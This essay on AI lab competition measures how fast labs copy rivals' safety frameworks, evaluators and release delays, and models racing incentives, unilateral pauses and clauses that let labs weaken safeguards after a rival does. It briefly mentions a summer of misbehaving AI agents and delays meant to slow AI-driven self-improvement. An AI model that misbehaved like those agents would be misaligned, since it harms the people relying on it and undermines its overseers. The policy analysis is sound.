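A lab that holds back gives up less if its rivals then do the same. Release lags can be measured for safety practices as well as products. The oldest example is the safety framework, a document stating which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them.

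Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days later, on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, 241 days after Anthropic's. Meta followed on 3 February 2025, 503 days after Anthropic, and xAI published a draft at 510 days.

The median lag for these four followers is 372 days, compared with 98 days for frontier labs matching a new product. A framework takes far less work than a reasoning model, so difficulty can't explain the difference, and the slower labs evidently saw less reason to hurry.

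Governments seem to have given the labs much of their reason to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul that opened on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI did so on the summit's opening day. Only OpenAI's framework did not come out just before or at the start of a summit, but OpenAI had described a similar policy in October 2023, when the British government was asking labs for their safety plans before its own summit.

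Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a lab, are a more recent case. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in an essay that Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, dates to 12 September 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed 17 days later, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI started its pilot in November, 50 to 79 days after Amodei's essay.

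That is about as fast as a lab typically matches a rival's product. But the Accord came between the two events, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside checks after a summer of misbehaving agents. Counting from Amodei's essay may also overstate the lag, because the essay only announced a commitment and Anthropic brought in its own evaluators some time later, whereas OpenAI was already starting work.

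| Practice | First lab | Followers | Possible outside cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI 90 days, Google DeepMind 241, Meta 503, xAI 510 | Government summits |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI 50–79 days | White House Accord |

Labs have been less ready to copy a rival's decision to hold back a model. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic withheld Mythos. It limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had asked it to. Even at Anthropic, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei resisted government requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

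The best example of copied restraint may come from Z.ai, a Chinese lab that first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, about four months after Anthropic had done the same with Mythos. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the lab held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners. The article contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Z.ai therefore copied Anthropic's restricted release but kept the restriction for a much shorter time. Two weeks was too short to reassure OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who on 17 August published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills.

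### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) theorizes that restraint spreads through a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that a responsible practice is workable and market forces then push its rivals to adopt it. In his account, other companies can use the safety methods the lab publishes, its risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry, and its practices attract good staff, whom rivals don't want to lose.

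Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The argument also explains why Anthropic builds frontier models. Amodei says a lab has more influence over its rivals when it leads, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. This makes it hard to tell restraint from ambition, since a lab that wants rivals to copy its restraint also has a reason to stay ahead of them.

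The dates modestly support Amodei's view. In both cases in the table, Anthropic moved first and others followed, as he would predict. But OpenAI led on general capability when it copied Anthropic's framework in 2023, so a lab evidently doesn't have to be in front to set an example. Amodei allows for this, saying the effect is only weaker for a lab that isn't leading. Most of the other framework dates fit government deadlines better than pressure from recruits, which wouldn't explain publication in the week before a summit.

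Government action doesn't rule out Anthropic's influence. Officials may find it easier to ask every lab for something once one lab has shown it can be done, and the White House recommended outside evaluators after Anthropic had committed to them. If so, Anthropic's example matters mainly because it gives governments something to require. That would be a different mechanism from the market forces Amodei describes, and it would stop working if governments lost interest.

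Copying can also lower standards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that risks are under control. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included that change among nine criticisms of Anthropic, along with its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the criticisms alongside Amodei's reply.

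Amodei answered by listing nine of his own decisions that had made AI safer at a cost to Anthropic, including the Mythos delay. He defended the weaker commitment as necessary for flexibility and described the spending as ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

To test the hiring mechanism directly, researchers would need to know why people chose one lab over another and whether rivals discussed those reasons before changing their policies. Labs could ask new recruits for their reasons in a short survey. For now, the main evidence for the mechanism is a claim by the chief executive whose strategy depends on it.

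## How long could one lab wait on its own?

A leading lab that postpones a product stays in first place as long as the delay is shorter than its lead:

remaining lead = lead − delay

For example, a lab that would have been 53 days ahead of its first follower is still 39 days ahead if it waits two weeks. If it waits 60 days, it ships a week after that rival.

Anthropic announced two delays of its own on 30 November 2026. In one, it put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO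 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic calls its other delay an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait longer, starting at 60 to 90 days.

The table applies these delays to the five features and the nine finished capability leads described earlier. It assumes rivals would have kept their actual dates, and it counts only frontier labs as followers.

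| Delay | Features where the leader stays first | Capability leads that still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| 42 days | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| 60 days | 3 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| 90 days | 2 of 5 | 4 of 9 |

The four capability leads that would have outlasted a 90-day delay all belonged to OpenAI. Anthropic's two leads that have ended lasted 40 and 84 days, so a six-week delay would have eliminated one and halved the other. These figures support Amodei, who called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Even a lab with a short lead could probably wait two weeks without losing it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when it most wants to use it for safety, which would cover a two-week delay but not a six-week one.

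### What the subtraction leaves out

A past lag overstates how long the leader could have waited without launching second if the rival already had a finished model. Suppose the rival launched 53 days after the leader but had its model ready for the last 30 of those days. If the leader had postponed its launch, the rival could have launched 23 days after the leader's original date, so the leader could have safely waited only that long.

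Rivals may also change their plans if a lab publicly promises to wait. A rival that is nearly ready may hurry, because it knows how long it has to ship first, while one that was rushing only to avoid coming second may slow down. A rival that only copies can't start until the leader ships, so a delay doesn't shorten the time the leader has the feature to itself.

A lab can lose first place without losing most of its customers. On the OpenRouter marketplace, a frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about twelve weeks. If a lab with a 53-day lead waited 90 days, it would be behind for 37 days, and its current model would lose about a quarter of its share in that time, assuming a steady rate of loss. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, so most labs would probably lose less.

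### Delaying a release, a training run or internal use

The subtraction works best for a delayed release. A lab can also delay training a model or using it internally, and these delays have different effects on its research.

A lab that delays a release gives up sales, but its staff can still use the finished model to build the next one, as Anthropic's did with Mythos. A lab that delays a training run can keep selling its current models and doing other research. A lab that delays internal use must keep doing research with an older model even though it has a better one. This delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

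By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had delayed a training run and promised to delay internal use of future models. Its voluntary safety practices also include pausing model launches, according to Lotz.

A waiting period needs a precise starting point, or a lab could use a nearly finished version of a model while waiting to use the final one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that a lab file a digital fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor. The lab could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

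The proposal would let labs keep training during the wait. If the wait blocked training, labs would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Their methods would also keep improving while training was paused, so capabilities might jump when it resumed.

Another choice is between a lag and a freeze, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines separately. A lag limits a lab to doing its research with models that are at least a certain number of months old, while a freeze bars it from using any model above a chosen capability level. Either rule can cover only the lab's own use or its customers' use as well. If a lag covered only internal use, other companies could in principle buy the new model and do AI research with it while its maker could not.

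### How much time the delays would gain

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay adds a median of only 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its other research continues. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, so the postponed run may use better ones. The next model could still reach customers up to six weeks late. Anthropic may therefore lose much more time in the market than it gains for safety in the long run.

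The 14-day wait has a larger effect if a lab keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The table gives the median delays in reaching AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before research use | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
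| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

The second milestone moves further because each delayed model slows work on the next. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous. All these figures are medians from very wide distributions.

A separate run of the same model gave similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because a lab's researchers keep working with the best AI model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates share a model, so their agreement is weak support for either.

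Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 60-day wait is about 16% of one year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is about 4%. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

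Limiting the computing power used to make models more capable might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and use no more than 15% of it to make models more capable. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year. But a lab that adopted the cap alone would delay only its own progress, and a year is longer than any lead in the table above.

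### Why racing labs go faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what constant share of its computing power to use for capability research. It devotes another 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers.

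A lab that spends more on research finishes the takeoff period sooner, but the time saved is less than proportional because computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. If a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Slower progress usually lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety knowledge has more time to build up. But it also prolongs the period with dangerous AI systems, so in some versions of the model a delay raises the risk.

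A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that speeds up therefore increases the risk to its rivals as well as itself, but it counts only its own loss, which is one third of the total. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of winning the commercial prize for leadership. A lab one year ahead of two equally fast rivals wins this prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

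Gan calls the reduction in risk from taking one more month the value of a month. He measures it in cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when the numbers are small. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the labs slow down until:

value of a month (racing) = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

value of a month (common rule) = *r*

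The racing formula weighs what a lab gains by finishing a month earlier against the added risk. The lab gains 0.25% because money now is worth more than money later, and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. It counts only a third of the added risk, so speeding up is worthwhile until the total risk rises by three times that gain, about 8.3%. Labs under a common rule count all of the risk and can't gain on one another, so they would accept another month's delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25%.

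The table shows what happens in several versions of the model:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

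These inputs are assumptions, not estimates of what real labs will do. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% on research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The 18 months is therefore built into the model, which calculates the 69 months.

The results also depend on these choices. If the contest is half as strong, racing labs spend only 8% on research and take 29.4 months. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't choose 50% however strong the contest is. When Gan lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe to 25%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%. But the contest then explains less than half of the difference on average, and the rest comes from labs ignoring the danger to others.

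### What one restrained lab achieves

Gan then has one lab slow down while the other two respond in their own interest. The table compares the result with a rule that holds all three labs to the same share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, all restrained | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
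| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's restraint therefore cuts the risk by up to 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%. About 14 of those points come from having one fewer dangerous project, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two labs had stayed at 50%. The other 4 or so come from those two labs slowing down.

Rivals might not slow down at all. With three labs, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's main scenario is exactly on this boundary, so rivals respond only to large changes.

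The restraint in this table lasts for years. Anthropic's delays are much shorter, and Gan's formula for the prize gives a rough estimate of how much they reduce a lab's chance of winning. A lab that arrives 14 days after two equally fast rivals has a 32.6% chance, compared with 33.3% if all three arrive together. A six-week delay lowers the chance to 31.1%, and a 90-day delay lowers it to 28.6%. Even in a model with intense racing, then, a short delay reduces a lab's chance only slightly, because arriving first helps but doesn't decide who wins.

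If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, so they have no incentive to race. Each lab's work also moves the whole industry forward, so a lab that contributes a third of the research is responsible for a third of both the speed and the danger. Because a smaller share reduces both in the same proportion, each lab chooses the same slow pace as it would under a common rule.

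Real labs are far less open than this ideal. Labs that publish models' weights may keep their methods private, and a lab that waits a few months to publish its findings has a head start until then. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings to catch up.

A preemption model instead describes when a lab will release something it has already built. For example, two labs have finished similar AI models. Each day of further testing, up to day 60, adds $1 million to a model's value, and launching first adds another $20 million. If both labs plan to launch on day 60, either can gain by launching on day 59, which gives the other a reason to choose day 58. This continues back to day 40, when launching first is worth no more than finishing the tests and launching second.

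In this example, one lab's restraint works much better than in Gan's model. If one lab credibly promises not to launch before day 60, its rival can test until day 59 and still be first, so both labs' models get nearly full testing. The rival has no reason to launch more than a day early because it only has to be first, whereas labs in Gan's model always gain by moving faster. A third lab that made no promise would restart the race.

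Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work Gan summarises, model two firms that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In Gan's model, labs race even when the risk is 75%, but he set the strength of the contest so that they would. He also has each lab choose one pace for the whole period, so a lab can't slow down now and speed up later if its rivals don't follow.

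Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. This is a practical problem for AI labs, which know little about one another's progress. Embedded evaluators could help by checking whether each lab is keeping to an agreed pace.

### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Rivals' releases can affect a lab's precautions as well as its speed. Some safety policies allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research group GovAI, found explicit or implied versions of this idea in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already on the market, withholding it from one more product makes little difference.

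The wording varied a lot as of October 2025:

- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.
- Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also call for regulation.
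- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September, but could still lower a model's security level if similar public models had weaker security.
- Meta looked at whether its model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools.

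Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to slow down unilaterally.

A shorter lag lets a lab invoke such clauses sooner. GPT-4 led for 352 days, during which OpenAI would have had no equally capable rival to cite. With a 53-day lag, a leader could cite one within two months, and a follower could cite the leader on the day it launches. Under Anthropic's 2024 wording, a rival that was about to pass the threshold was enough, even if it had released nothing.

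Frequent matches also give companies more chances to weaken their safeguards. Suppose two labs take turns releasing models, and each accepts 5% more risk than the other's latest model. If they match each other every 53 days, the accepted risk rises by about 40% over a year's seven or so rounds, compared with 5% if there is only one round a year. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would prevent this escalation, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful lab.

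A company can use one of these clauses properly only if it knows that the rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish either. Anthropic wasn't sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold when it released the model, and a rival's model is harder to test than one's own. Outside observers misjudged GPT-5.5, which seemed to equal Mythos until testers tried a newer version. Safeguards are also hard to compare because companies keep some of them secret.

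Total risk can rise even if the comparison is accurate. Bad medical advice, for example, does more harm if it reaches more people. If a company with 100 million users drops a safeguard because a competitor with 10 million users lacks it, the larger company exposes ten times as many people as the competitor does. Someone could also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could do alone.

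### Who else would have to slow down?

How much a lab can achieve by waiting alone depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a lab can take some steps by itself, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators. But he also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some agreements between competitors could be illegal without government support. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China.

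Amodei still opposes a complete pause because he thinks that powerful AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. The White House Accord covers safety checks but not the pace of development, so it doesn't provide the speed limit he wants. In Gan's model, such checks also lead racing labs to spend more on capability research. If every lab raises its safety spending from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

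The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland argues that America's lead over China is far too short for that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, America should continue as slowly as it could without losing.

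The measured lags support the claim that the lead is too short. Kimi K3 was about four to five months behind the American models it matched, and even the forecast of 11 months for Chinese labs to match Mythos is well short of "many years". But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in America would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

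*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power is a better measure of America's advantage over China than months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI does more of the research, having more computing power becomes like having more researchers. On this view, the United States could give up some of its current lead and still move faster later. The argument is weaker if China pools its computing power and the United States doesn't, or if export controls on chips fail.

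OpenAI has proposed limits that all developers would observe. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not go past a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Labs could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that it is also hard to compare between labs and misses improvements made after pretraining.

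Others think a lab should stop even without an agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes this position, calls it "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would rather have careful labs build up a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, because safety measures take time and money that only a lab with a lead can spare. He argues that if the leaders paused, the labs behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

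The short leads in the table above are a problem for Alexander's plan too, since a lab with a typical 12-week lead could wait only 12 weeks before losing it. Vitalik (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan amounts to openly trying to win the race, because both approaches require the supposed good side to build dangerous AI as fast as possible. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pushes its rivals to race.

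In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that people who leave labs and explain why do succeed in raising the alarm. If so, one benefit of stopping is its effect on governments and the public, which neither a release lag nor Gan's model captures.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a unilateral pause that limits what the lab would lose. The lab would stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving thinks a promise to pause only if others do would be harder to carry out, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

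If no rival joined in, a six-week trial pause would use up half of a 12-week lead and all of a 40-day lead like Anthropic's in 2024. Either lab could set the length of the trial in advance, but it would also have to decide what counts as a rival joining the pause, since a rival might announce a delay it had already planned. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the same doubt about Anthropic's own delay, asking whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway.
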